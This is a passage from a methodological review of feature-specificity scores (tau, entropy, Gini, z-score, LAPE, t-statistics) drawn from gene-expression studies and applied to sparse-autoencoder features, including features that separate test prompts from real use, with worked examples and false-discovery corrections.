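- SPM is xₜ² / Σx². Squaring gives the largest rates more weight, so C's high rate in safety tests counts heavily against it. SPM ranks D above C.
- Expression enrichment, EE, divides a context's share of the feature's activity by its share of the activity of all features together. PEM, the preferential expression measure, is log₁₀ of EE, and it is negative where a feature is less active than expected.
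- The Jensen–Shannon score compares the feature's shares with those of an ideal feature that is active only in context t.
- The z-score is (xₜ − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's rates.

PEM's correction matters when some contexts make every feature more active. C's PEM in capability tests would be log₁₀(0.50/0.20) = 0.40 if those tests had 20 percent of all feature activity, but only 0.10 if they had 40 percent. In a TopK dictionary, about the same number of features fire on every token, so the correction has little effect on rates measured per token. For rates measured per document, it partly compensates for longer documents in some contexts.

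Biologists often use the Jensen–Shannon score for RNA molecules that don't code for proteins, as in *An expanded landscape of human long noncoding RNA*. With e for the ideal feature's shares, the divergence is

JS = H((p + e)/2) − (H(p) + H(e))/2

and the score is 1 − √JS. The formula appears to use the whole profile, but the terms for every context except t cancel. With q for the share pₜ, what remains is

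JS = 1 + ½ [q log₂ q − (1 + q) log₂(1 + q)]

This falls steadily as q rises, so within a single context the Jensen–Shannon score ranks features in the same order as their shares do. Ranking features by their highest score across contexts gives the same order as TSI and tau. The score can't separate C from D either.

A more serious problem with the z-score is that it stays the same when every rate rises by the same amount, so it doesn't distinguish a feature that is silent outside one context from a feature that is active everywhere and slightly more active in one. Subtracting 0.10 from each of feature D's rates would leave a feature that fires only in capability tests, so D gets the highest z-score possible with five contexts, 1.79. Feature C gets 1.22 because its second high rate increases the standard deviation.

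| Score | Feature C | Feature D | More specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy H (low = specific) | 1.37 | 2.00 | C |
| Q for capability tests (low = specific) | 2.37 | 3.00 | C |
| Gini, rescaled | 0.69 | 0.38 | C |
| Counts, cut-off 5 percent | 0.75 | 0 | C |
| Tau | 0.75 | 0.75 | tie |
| TSI | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.44 | 0.44 | tie |
| PEM, equal overall activity | 0.40 | 0.40 | tie |
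| SPM | 0.56 | 0.80 | D |
| z-score | 1.22 | 1.79 | D |

### Merging contexts

Averaging feature C's rates within each group reduces the five contexts to two, with rates of 0.375 for tests and 0.017 for real use. Tau rises from 0.75 to 0.96, although the feature hasn't changed, because firing in both kinds of test lowers tau only when they are counted as separate contexts.

Entropy can separate these two effects. The five-context entropy is always the entropy between groups plus the average entropy within groups, weighted by each group's share. For feature C, the 1.37 bits consist of 0.34 between tests and real use, 0.93 within tests and 0.10 within real use. Most of the entropy therefore comes from firing almost equally in the two kinds of test, which is no objection to calling the feature test-specific. (The two averaged rates have an entropy of 0.25 bits instead of 0.34, because averaging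 removes the effect of having three kinds of real use and only two kinds of test.)

Swarna, Booeshaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Determining gene specificity from multivariate single-cell RNA sequencing data*, make this property a requirement. They argue that a specificity measure should run from 0 to 1, vary smoothly with the data, not depend on the order of the categories, and behave consistently when categories are subdivided. They show that only their entropy-based measure meets all four requirements, and they criticise tau and similar scores for failing the last. That is a good reason to prefer entropy when contexts form a hierarchy, such as kinds of test within tests, but it matters less for a flat list such as languages.

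### With two contexts, the scores agree

Suppose the only contexts are tests and deployment. Let a be the higher of a feature's two rates, b the lower, and r = b/a their ratio, which lies between 0 and 1. The main scores then become:

- τ = 1 − r
- TSI = 1/(1 + r)
- rescaled Gini = (1 − r)/(1 + r)
- H = log₂(1 + r) − (r/(1 + r)) log₂ r

The first three scores fall as r rises. H rises from 0 to 1 bit, because its derivative, log₂(1/r)/(1 + r)², is positive for every r between 0 and 1. Since low entropy means high specificity, all four scores rank the features in order of r. SPM, which becomes 1/(1 + r²), and the Jensen–Shannon score also give this order. The z-score cannot rank these features, because it equals 0.71 for every feature whose two rates differ.

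All four scores also avoid the misleading ranking that a difference of means gave in the Gemma pilot. It ranked feature 134 above feature 15800, even though feature 134 has a tau of only 0.14 and feature 15800 has a tau of 0.79.

With two contexts, then, the choice between entropy and tau matters little. The decisions that matter are those that change r, such as the firing threshold, the pooling method, how many documents to use and how to select them for each context, and whether to take logarithms. If one feature has mean activations of 30 and 6 and another has 0.5 and 0.15, the first is more specific on the raw scale, with a ratio of 0.20 against 0.30. After applying log₂(1 + x), the ratios are 0.57 and 0.34, so the second is more specific. *GEGA (Gallus Enriched Gene Annotation)*, an online atlas of chicken genes, offers tau on both raw and logarithmic values for a similar reason, warning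 that tissue specificity is "very sensitive to the chosen indicator".

Cut-offs need care because the same value can select different features under different scores, even when the scores rank features in the same order. A feature that is ten times as active in one of two contexts as in the other has a tau of 0.90, a TSI of 0.91, a rescaled Gini of 0.82 and an entropy of 0.44 bits. A cut-off of 0.85 would include it under tau and TSI but exclude it under Gini.

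Biologists don't agree on a cut-off for tau. *A Pan-Cancer Analysis of microRNA Tissue Specificity and Its Association with Dysregulation* uses 0.80, Lüleci and Yılmaz use 0.85, and the chicken atlas uses 0.90. Insulin, a textbook pancreas-specific gene, scored 0.89 in the data of Golomb and colleagues, so it would miss the strictest cut-off. With two contexts, these cut-offs correspond to activity ratios of 5, 6.7 and 10. With 27 tissues, they don't correspond to a single ratio, so there is no reason to carry them over to a comparison of tests and deployment.

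### The benchmark of nine scores

With more contexts, the scores can rank features differently, so the choice of score needs some justification. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi made the best-known comparison, testing counts, tau, TSI, Gini, entropy, the z-score, SPM, EE and PEM. They rescaled all nine to run from 0 to 1. For scores that give one value per tissue, they used the highest value in the row. Their main dataset covered 18,754 human genes in 27 tissues.

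They first tested stability by calculating each score on all 27 tissues and on 1,000 random subsets of five, then correlating the results. Tau, Gini, counts, PEM and entropy had mean correlations above 0.4. The correlations for TSI, SPM and EE were between 0 and 0.2. The z-score's correlation was negative, so genes that looked more specific by z-score in the full data tended to look less specific in the subsets.

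They then compared humans with mice. A gene's specificity should be mostly similar in the two species, so a good score should give similar values to corresponding genes. Across 16 shared tissues, the human and mouse values had a correlation above 0.69 for every score except the z-score, so this test rules out the z-score but hardly distinguishes the others.

The last comparison used known gene functions. Genes for sperm production should be specific to the testis, genes for nervous-system processes to neural tissue, and genes for processing foreign chemicals to the liver and kidney. Genes for protein folding, membrane organisation and RNA splicing should be active everywhere. All nine scores correctly rated the broadly active groups as non-specific. For the groups expected to be specific, only tau gave more genes a score near 1 than near 0.

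With a cut-off of 0.8 for every score, tau also identified almost all the tissue-specific genes that any other score did, plus additional ones. The additional genes' functions matched their tissue, so the other scores had probably missed real cases. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi concluded that tau was the best score overall, that Gini performed similarly and that counts worked well with a suitable threshold.

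### Why tau won

Part of tau's advantage comes from how its scale spaces the values. Tau and TSI rank genes identically within any set of tissues, yet tau passed the stability test and TSI did poorly. EE and PEM also rank genes identically, since one is the logarithm of the other, but one did well and the other poorly. If silent genes were treated the same way under both scores, a rank correlation would have given both scores in each pair the same result, so the benchmark's correlations must have depended on how the values were spaced. In the benchmark, genes with a tau between 0.85 and 0.95 had a TSI between 0.20 and 0.43, which matches the formula linking tau and TSI for 27 tissues.

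The common cut-off of 0.8 favoured tau for the same reason. For a gene that is equally active in k of the 27 tissues and silent in the rest, tau, rescaled Gini and counts all equal (27 − k)/26. Rescaled entropy is 1 − log k / log 27, and TSI is 1/k.

| Active tissues (k) | Tau, Gini, counts | Entropy, rescaled | TSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
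| 6 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

At a cut-off of 0.8, tau accepts such a gene if it is active in up to six tissues, while entropy and TSI accept it only if it is active in one. Tau was therefore bound to classify more genes as specific. The functional evidence suggests that this broader definition is useful to biologists, but a lower cut-off would have broadened the other scores' definitions too. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi repeated the test at 0.6 and 0.4, with similar results, but again used the same cut-off for every score. Even at 0.4, TSI would reject a gene shared equally by three tissues.

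The z-score has a more fundamental problem, which rescaling can't fix. It isn't affected by a gene's baseline expression, so it ranks genes differently from the other scores. The benchmark identifies it as the score most sensitive to the number of tissues and the only one that uses the standard deviation. Its maximum is (n − 1)/√n, which is 5.0 for 27 tissues and 1.79 for five. With a subset of five tissues, a housekeeping gene with one slightly raised value can come close to that maximum.

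### What "best" means without ground truth

There is no reference list of how specific each gene really is, so the benchmark had to use substitutes, each with limits. Stability is desirable, but a score that gave every gene nearly the same value would also be stable. Agreement with known functions is more persuasive, although a gene can have a specialised function without being confined to one tissue. Swarna and colleagues give the example of Pax7, the standard marker for muscle stem cells in mice, which wasn't among their top markers because it is also active in a common type of muscle fibre nucleus. They found the same pattern in a second dataset. A score that ranked Pax7 low would do worse in a test based on known functions, even though it had measured the gene's expression correctly. Swarna and colleagues also object to judging scores by how many specific genes they find.

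Another option is to create the ground truth artificially. In *SPECS*, Everaert, Volders and colleagues (2020) raised the counts of selected genes in one tissue and checked whether each score ranked those genes highly. Their own score, which compares individual samples instead of averages, outperformed tau. Which score does best thus depends partly on the test, and there is no established test for the features of language models. Researchers could easily adapt this one by adding firings to a table of recorded activations and seeing which scores recover the altered features.

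For genes, the choice between the leading scores makes little difference. Golomb and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between tau and Gini across their 18,234 genes. Features could behave differently because most are far sparser than genes. Also, two scores can correlate highly over a whole list and still disagree about the top hundred entries. A sensible approach is to rank features by tau and by either Gini or entropy, then look at those whose positions differ most. Features like D, with one high rate and a steady background, will be among them.

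### Keeping the level

Nearly all of these scores, like the entropy score for language-specific neurons, ignore a feature's absolute level. Multiplying all of a feature's rates by the same number doesn't change its tau, TSI, Gini, entropy or z-score. Feature B from the first section and feature C after merging both have a tau of 0.96, although C fires on nearly eight times as many tests.

Features that never fire in the second context all have a tau of 1, however rarely they fire in the first. Adding a small constant to every firing rate separates them. With a constant of 0.01, a feature that fires on 90 percent of tests and no chats has a tau of 0.99, while one that fires on 0.3 percent of tests and no chats has a tau of 0.23. Schug and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they worked with counts of sequenced gene fragments. Choosing the constant requires judging how rare a feature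 can be before it stops being interesting, so the constant acts like a gradual activity floor.

Another solution is to report level and specificity separately. Bot and Davila-Velderrain (2026), in *Gene specificity landscapes for comparative transcriptomic analysis*, draw a line for each gene, using 50 thresholds that cover the range of expression. At each threshold, the height of the line is the gene's breadth, the fraction of samples in which its expression exceeds that threshold. They summarise the line with three numbers:

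- the area under it
- its average rate of decline, which shows how uniform the expression is
- a specificity score called lbSpec, which is high for genes that are strongly expressed in only a few samples

We can draw the same line for feature C. All five contexts exceed any threshold below 0.01, four exceed those between 0.01 and 0.02, two exceed those between 0.02 and 0.35, and only capability tests exceed those between 0.35 and 0.40. The area under the line is 0.16, the mean of C's five rates. With fine enough thresholds, the area equals the mean rate for any feature, so it preserves the level that tau discards.

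lbSpec is less of a departure. Bot and Davila-Velderrain describe it as a weighted average along the line, in which each segment has a weight of 1 minus the breadth. If the average runs from zero to the gene's maximum, it equals 1 − mean/max, and tau is the same quantity multiplied by n/(n − 1). That would explain why they found that lbSpec closely matches tau. A reviewer for the journal eLife asked for a fuller comparison with tau and Gini, and both reviewers wanted to know how much the results depend on the number of thresholds.

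The method needs many samples, as Bot and Davila-Velderrain acknowledge. With only two contexts, the breadth can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the line contains no more information than the two firing rates. For a comparison of tests and deployment, plotting each feature's tau against the higher of its two firing rates is simpler. This plot separates features that are specific and frequent from those that are specific but rare.

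### Scores without error bars

None of these formulas includes the number of documents behind each rate. A feature that fires in 5 of 100 tests and 0 of 100 chats gets the same tau of 1 as a feature that fires in 500 of 10,000 tests and 0 of 10,000 chats, though the evidence for the second is much stronger. Suppose a feature's true rates are 5 percent in tests and 1 percent in chats, which gives a true tau of 0.8. In a sample of 100 independent chats, the feature has a 37 percent chance of never firing, and if that happens, its measured tau will be 1 as long as it fires in at least one test.

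Researchers average the samples in each context before calculating the score, which also removes the variation between samples. When Everaert and colleagues increased the variance of their altered genes by up to 50 times, the older scores, including tau, Gini and the z-score, did not change. The standard deviation in the z-score measures how much the averages differ between tissues, not how reliable each average is.

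Resampling can supply the missing error bar. Swarna and colleagues typically draw 100 balanced subsets of their biological replicates, calculate the scores on each, and report the mean and standard deviation. For features, resampling should use whole documents, or groups of documents that share a source, rather than tokens. Some scores are noisier than others. When Schug and colleagues resampled their replicates, the standard deviation of H was below 0.2 bits for 97 percent of genes, but that of Q could reach 1 bit, probably because the logarithm magnifies errors in small shares. Resampling can't help with a feature that never fired in the sampled chats, because every resample will also contain zero firings, and tau will be 1 each time, with an apparent error of zero.

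## Specificity scores tried on neural networks

Researchers have tried several specificity scores on neural networks, mostly to find units that respond to one class of image or one language. Image classes and languages are convenient test cases because the labels are clear and researchers can test a unit's specificity by switching it off. If the model uses a unit only for French, switching it off should make the model worse at French but not at other languages.

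### Image classes

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored the units of image classifiers with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation over the other classes. Since μ_rest / μ_max equals 1 − τ, the index equals τ / (2 − τ) and ranks units in the same order as tau.

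Morcos and colleagues then switched off units one at a time and measured the damage to the network's performance. In a network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage (0.095). In one that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, mainly because of the early layers, so more selective units tended to matter less. However, they measured the damage over all classes together, which is a poor way to detect a unit that serves only one class. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that ablation can show whether a trained network relies on selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them.

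A high score can also overstate how well a unit detects its category. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same units of AlexNet, an image classifier. One unit looked like a detector for monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, and its selectivity index was 0.92, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.96. But the images included 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 contained only 5 percent of them, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

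A lower threshold catches many more monarchs, but about 99 percent of the images above the threshold that best separated monarchs from other images showed something else. Only one image in 580 was a monarch, so even a modest false alarm rate produced far more false alarms than true detections. The measures also gave conflicting results for whole layers. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a single class make up more than 90 percent of their top 60 images.

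### Language activation probability entropy

Tang and colleagues score neurons by the entropy of their firing rates across languages, described earlier, and call this score language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They compute it from Wikipedia text and keep the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out any that don't reach the activity floor in at least one language. They then assign each remaining neuron to every language in which its firing rate exceeds the floor.

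A neuron can therefore belong to more than one language. Suppose a neuron in the largest LLaMA-2 model, where the floor is 0.515, fires on 60 percent of Chinese tokens, 55 percent of Japanese tokens and 1 percent of tokens in each of five other languages. Its entropy is 1.30 bits out of a possible 2.81. If that is among the lowest 1 percent, the neuron counts as both Chinese and Japanese.

To test the selection, Tang and colleagues set the chosen neurons to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. They compared LAPE with four other ways of choosing 1 percent of the model's neurons or parameters:

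- neurons that fire on more than 95 percent of a language's tokens
- neurons whose mean activations, instead of firing rates, have low entropy across languages
- parameters that change little during further training in one or two languages but a lot in the others
- neurons chosen at random

Switching off the neurons that LAPE identified for one language mainly raised perplexity in that language. The effect was less precise when neurons were chosen by the entropy of their mean activations, and the remaining methods showed no clear pattern by language.

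The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 also answered open-ended questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The last column of the table gives the lowest score that resulted from switching off another language's neurons.

| Language of the answers | Nothing off | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Most harmful other language off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
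| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Each language's score falls most when its own neurons are turned off, and turning off random neurons makes little difference. Each score also falls at least slightly when any other language's neurons are off, and French answers get almost as bad without the Spanish neurons as without the French ones.

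Activating the neurons can also change the language the model replies in. LLaMA-2 often replies in English to questions in other languages, and it answered in Indonesian in only 40 percent of the cases where it should have. Raising the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text increased this to 99 percent.

### What the neuron counts show

LAPE selected about 23,000 neurons in the largest LLaMA-2 model, most of them near the input or the output. The second layer had about 7,000, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and the final layers convert that representation back into words.

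About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, and switching off either set impaired the model in both languages. Tang and colleagues think the likely reason is that the two languages, though unrelated, share many written characters. This was an early sign that the score might be detecting writing systems as well as languages.

English had only 836 neurons of its own, while each of the other six languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. Tang and colleagues suspect that English needs fewer because it makes up about 90 percent of the training data. Their counts for BLOOM, a model trained on a more balanced mix of languages, only partly support this. English makes up a third of BLOOM's training data and has the fewest neurons, about 450. But Vietnamese, with 3 percent of the data, has only about 550, while Indonesian, with 1.4 percent, has about 2,800.

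Another possibility is that LLaMA-2 uses many of the neurons it needs for English to process every language. A neuron that is essential for English but also fires on French and Chinese has high entropy, so LAPE would never select it. The count of 836 therefore doesn't estimate how many neurons the model needs for English.

### Why firing rates beat mean activations

Tang and colleagues don't explain why mean activations worked less well, but a likely reason is that a few extreme values can dominate a mean. Suppose a neuron fires on 20 percent of tokens in each of the seven languages, usually with a strength of 0.5, so its mean activation is 0.1. If it also reaches a strength of 90 on 1 percent of Indonesian tokens, its Indonesian mean rises to about 1.0. Indonesian then accounts for 62 percent of the sum of the seven means, and their entropy falls from 2.81 bits to 1.92. The entropy of the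 firing rates barely changes, correctly indicating that switching off this neuron would affect all seven languages.

The problem is worse in these models because their activation functions can produce small negative values. A neuron's mean activation can therefore be close to zero or negative, and dividing such means by their sum doesn't give sensible shares. LLaMA-2 also multiplies each neuron's activation by a second number before passing it on, so the activation alone is a poor measure of how much the neuron contributes.

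Neither detail applies to the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are never negative and enter the decoder's sum directly. But extreme values can still mislead. Andrylie and colleagues describe a feature in Llama 3.2 1B that counts as Japanese by firing rate but responds very strongly to certain Bulgarian word parts, so someone who judged it by its strongest activations could easily mistake it for a Bulgarian feature.

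### SAE-LAPE

Andrylie and colleagues adapted LAPE to features as SAE-LAPE, using 15 languages and between 40,000 and 120,000 tokens of each. They compute the entropy, but they selected their 540 features using the criteria described earlier, which depend only on how often a feature fires. The results therefore support comparing firing rates more than they support using entropy.

Most of these features are in the middle and late layers. Another 503 features met the minimum thresholds but were shared by several languages. Those shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers, which fits Tang and colleagues' account of a shared representation in the middle of the model.

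To test the features, Andrylie and colleagues steered the model by changing its activations at every token:

x_new = x + α z_max d

Here d is the feature's direction, z_max is its highest activation in the collected text, and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the feature. They applied this to all of a language's features at once, across all layers.

With α = −0.1, suppressing the Korean features raised the perplexity of Korean text from about 40 to 143, while no other language's perplexity rose by more than 4. Features also had an advantage over neurons for Hindi. Suppressing the Hindi features raised the perplexity of Hindi from about 10 to 31 and that of Turkish from about 62 to 89. Suppressing the Hindi neurons raised the perplexity of Hindi by only 0.5 but that of Turkish by 20, so their effects were hardly specific to Hindi. Features didn't always do better. Suppressing the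 Russian features raised the perplexity of Russian by 1.0 and that of Bulgarian, which has a similar starting value, by 1.5.

Suppressing features can also damage task performance in ways that perplexity doesn't reveal. Andrylie and colleagues tested the model on XWinograd, in which it chooses between two interpretations of a sentence, so guessing gives 50 percent. Suppressing the Japanese features in all layers, with α = −0.2, reduced accuracy in English from 81 to 52 percent, which shows that features can fire specifically for one language and still affect another. Suppressing the French features left accuracy in French unchanged. When they suppressed features only in layers 3 to 13, accuracy mostly changed by only a few points.

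Positive steering made the model more likely to write in the chosen language, but stronger steering also produced more incoherent text. The features were more reliable for detecting languages than for steering. To identify the language of a text, Andrylie and colleagues counted how often each language's features fired and chose the language with the highest count. For Llama 3.2 1B, this method was slightly less accurate than fastText, a standard language classifier, but much more accurate than the same method with neurons. For two Gemma 2 models, features and neurons performed about equally well overall, with poor results for some languages.

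In one error, the classifier labelled a German sentence about a Russian chess player as Russian because it contained her name in Cyrillic as well as in transliteration. There were also 26 Russian features and only 13 German ones, so Russian had more chances to add to its count. A detector that sums over features needs to correct for the number of features each context has.

### Monolinguality, a difference of means

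Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a simpler score, which they call monolinguality:

ν = (mean activation in language L) − (average of the mean activations in the other languages)

One study computed a language-specificity score for features of two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 sentences in ten languages. The sentences were translations of one another, so differences in subject matter can't explain the results. In most languages, a single feature in each layer scored far above the rest.

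This is a difference of means, the kind of score that gave a misleading ranking in the Gemma pilot on test prompts, and it has a similar weakness here. Suppose one feature averages 10 in both French and Spanish and 0 in the other eight languages, while another averages 8 in French and 0 everywhere else. For French, ν is 8.9 for the shared feature and 8 for the exclusive one, so the shared feature ranks higher. Tau reverses the order, with 0.89 for the shared feature and 1 for the exclusive one. Something similar happened in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

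Still, the score found features that affect the model's predictions. Deng and colleagues removed the directions of a language's top two features from the activations. This made the model much worse at predicting text in that language, while the effect on other languages was generally much smaller. In some layers, removing both French features worsened predictions of French text by more than the sum of their separate effects. Two features may be able to substitute for each other, in which case removing only one does little, and testing candidates one at a time would understate their importance.

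A difference of means probably works better for languages, which are present on nearly every token, than for tests. A feature that responds to an occasional phrase would have a low average, so it could rank low even if it never fired anywhere else.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the features respond only to individual words. They took sentences that end in a noun and replaced the noun with its translation into another language. A French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly after a Spanish sentence than it did alone, and activated its own language's feature less, so the features must use the surrounding text as well as the word itself. But the surrounding text had both Spanish spelling and Spanish vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't show which aspect of Spanish the features detect.

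### Language or script?

The strongest criticism of these results is that the selected units may respond to a language's script. Hindi text differs from English in script as well as in grammar and vocabulary, and a score that compares the two languages can't separate these differences. Similarly, a comparison of tests with chats can't separate testing from prompt format.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated script from language by romanising text. A program rewrote sentences from languages such as Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters, leaving the words and their order unchanged. Verma and colleagues then ran LAPE and SAE-LAPE separately on the original and romanised versions and compared the selected units using Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either.

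If the units represented the language itself, the two sets would be nearly the same. In Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity was typically below 0.3 for both neurons and features. For two sets of 100 units, that means they share fewer than 47. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi changed most of the selected units. The overlap with English units was close to zero, so the model wasn't simply treating romanised text as English.

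The difference persisted beyond the first layers, where the model has just converted the characters into tokens. The similarity peaked at about 0.3 in the middle of the network for neurons and stayed low throughout for features.

In a second experiment, Verma and colleagues kept the script and shuffled the words within each sentence. This changed the selected units much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the similarity often exceeded 0.7, or at least 82 shared units in two sets of 100. Units for some Latin-alphabet languages were less stable, perhaps because those languages share letters and word fragments and so differ more in how these combine.

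Jaccard similarity can exaggerate change, because a unit that moves from just inside a cut-off to just outside counts as completely different even if its activity has hardly changed. The same would happen after shuffling, but the overlap there was much higher, so the cut-offs can't account for most of the effect of romanisation.

Another objection is that the models may not understand romanised text, since it is rarer and automatic transliteration doesn't always match the way people type. Verma and colleagues tested this by having larger models translate romanised text. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B did so with considerable success, yet their native and romanised units still had little overlap, so poor comprehension is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

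The shuffling result is weaker evidence about script. A shuffled French sentence is still recognisably French, so a perfect detector of French should keep firing on it. The experiment shows that the units depend little on word order, but they could be responding to vocabulary, spelling or script. They cannot be detecting script alone, because the scores identify separate units for French, Spanish and Vietnamese, which all use Latin letters. The evidence best supports the narrower conclusion that most of these units are specific to a language as written in a particular script.

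Some units were still selected after the text was romanised, and they seem to carry more general information. Verma and colleagues trained linear probes on different groups of units to predict properties of each language, such as its family, grammar and sound system. The units selected in both scripts gave the best predictions.

The script-bound units also affect the model's output. In Llama 3.2 1B, Verma and colleagues took the neurons selected only for Hindi in its native script and replaced their activations with the averages from English text. The model switched to fluent English. The same replacement for neurons selected in both scripts raised perplexity by only 5 percent. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show what a unit represents. Switching off or replacing these neurons changes the model's Hindi whether they represent Hindi or only its usual script, so distinguishing the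 two required changing the input.

### A t-statistic for cell lines and tissue

A different kind of score comes from work on EpiBERT, a model of chromatin (the packed form of DNA in cells). EpiBERT uses DNA sequence together with measurements of which stretches of chromatin are open and so accessible to the cell's machinery. *What Does a Chromatin Foundation Model Know About a Petri Dish?* explains that researchers train such models mostly on cell lines, which grow in a laboratory dish, and then apply them to living tissue, so it is useful to know whether the model represents the two differently.

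*Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* introduces the Context Divergence Score to find features that differ between cell lines and tissue. The data cover six matched conditions from blood, liver and lymph. Without matching, a liver feature could look like a tissue feature just because more of the tissue samples came from livers. Matching therefore makes this design a closer model for comparing tests with deployment than the language studies are.

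The score is a t-statistic, a difference of means divided by its estimated error. In its usual form, with means m, standard deviations s and numbers of observations n, it is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Unlike tau or entropy, a t-statistic accounts for the noise and number of measurements. But it measures how certain a difference is, not how specific the feature is. If a feature averages 10.2 in one context and 10.0 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2 and 10,000 observations per context, t is about 7, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference, but tau is only 0.02. A sensible search would use a t-statistic to remove features whose differences could be due to chance and a specificity score to rank the rest.

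After the strict Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, the number of significant features rose from 57 in an early layer to 215 in a late one. These counts probably depend on treating many stretches of DNA from the same samples as separate observations. If each of the three matched pairs counted as one observation, a feature would need a t-statistic of about 200 to pass the correction for 2,000 tests. The counts are therefore better evidence about these samples than about cell lines and tissue in general.

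Interventions give some further support. *Auditing a Multi-Modal Chromatin Foundation Model with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that ablating the selected features had a large effect (Cohen's d of 1.79, or 1.79 standard deviations). Steering along the context direction closed only 11.2 percent of the gap between the model's predictions for the two contexts, though this was 4.5 times as much as random steering achieved.

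The features were also enriched for the binding patterns of proteins that control cell identity, such as HNF4A in liver and PAX5 in lymph. This makes the features biologically plausible, but it also suggests that many of them mark differences specific to one lineage, such as how liver tissue differs from liver cells in a dish, rather than a general difference between tissue and cell lines. Checking this would require finding the features in two of the three lineages (liver, blood and lymph) and testing them on the third.

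## False discoveries among thousands of features

Activity floors exist partly because rare features can get perfect specificity scores by chance. With equal numbers of tests and chats, a feature that is unrelated to testing and fires in five documents has a 1 in 32 chance of firing only in tests. Among 10,000 such features, about 312 will. Reading the five documents a feature fires in may not reveal that its score is due to chance, since any five tests have something in common.

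### Rare features look too specific

Perfect scores are the extreme case of a more general bias. When a feature fires in only a few documents, its measured entropy is too low on average. For example, a feature that fires equally often in five contexts has a true entropy of 2.32 bits. If it fires in five sampled documents, its measured entropy reaches 2.32 bits only when each document comes from a different context, which happens 4 percent of the time. On average, the measured entropy is 1.61 bits.

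For larger samples, the average shortfall is roughly

(k − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where k is the number of contexts and N is the number of documents in which the feature fires. With five contexts, this is about 0.06 bits for 50 documents and 0.006 bits for 500.

Tau has the same problem, because it compares the other contexts with whichever one happens to be highest. With two equally large contexts, a feature that fires in five documents and has no preference for either context has a true tau of 0 but an average measured tau of 0.51. Ranking by either score therefore moves rare features towards the top even if no feature in the dictionary is related to the contexts.

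Schug and colleagues had this problem with genes. Besides microarray data, they used counts of sequenced RNA fragments, with totals ranging from 1,933 for the adrenal gland to 331,582 for the central nervous system. Many widely expressed genes had no fragments from the lightly sampled tissues, so the counts gave lower entropies than the microarrays did. They left out genes with fewer than five fragments and, for the rest, added one to every count, the adjustment mentioned earlier. This improves the ranking but doesn't show whether a gene could have ranked high by chance.

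### P-values and shuffled labels

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here, the null hypothesis is that the feature has no relation to the context. For the feature that fired in five tests and no chats, the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03.

That calculation is easy because the result is a simple count. For entropy, tau or a score with an activity floor, researchers can shuffle the labels instead. They leave every document's activations as they are, reassign the labels "test" and "chat" at random, and recompute the score. After B shuffles,

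p = (1 + number of shuffles with a score at least as extreme) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in interpretability research, recommends this formula for many kinds of explanations. The formula is valid for any number of shuffles B, but the p-value can't fall below 1/(B + 1), which is 1/101 for 100 shuffles.

Shuffling also accounts for the bias in entropy. A feature that fires in five documents still fires in five after the shuffle, so its shuffled entropies are too low by as much as the real one.

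Each shuffle should apply to all features at once, which preserves the correlations between them and lets a researcher check the list as a whole. If 400 features fire only in tests, and the shuffled data contain 312 such features on average, then about 78 percent of the list is probably due to chance, though a researcher could not tell this from the 400 perfect scores alone.

### Correcting for the number of tests

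In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B. If no feature in such a dictionary were related to testing, about 6,550 could still pass a p-value threshold of 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it requires a p-value of at most 0.0000004, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5 percent. That is stricter than most searches need, since a list of 100 candidates is still useful if five are wrong.

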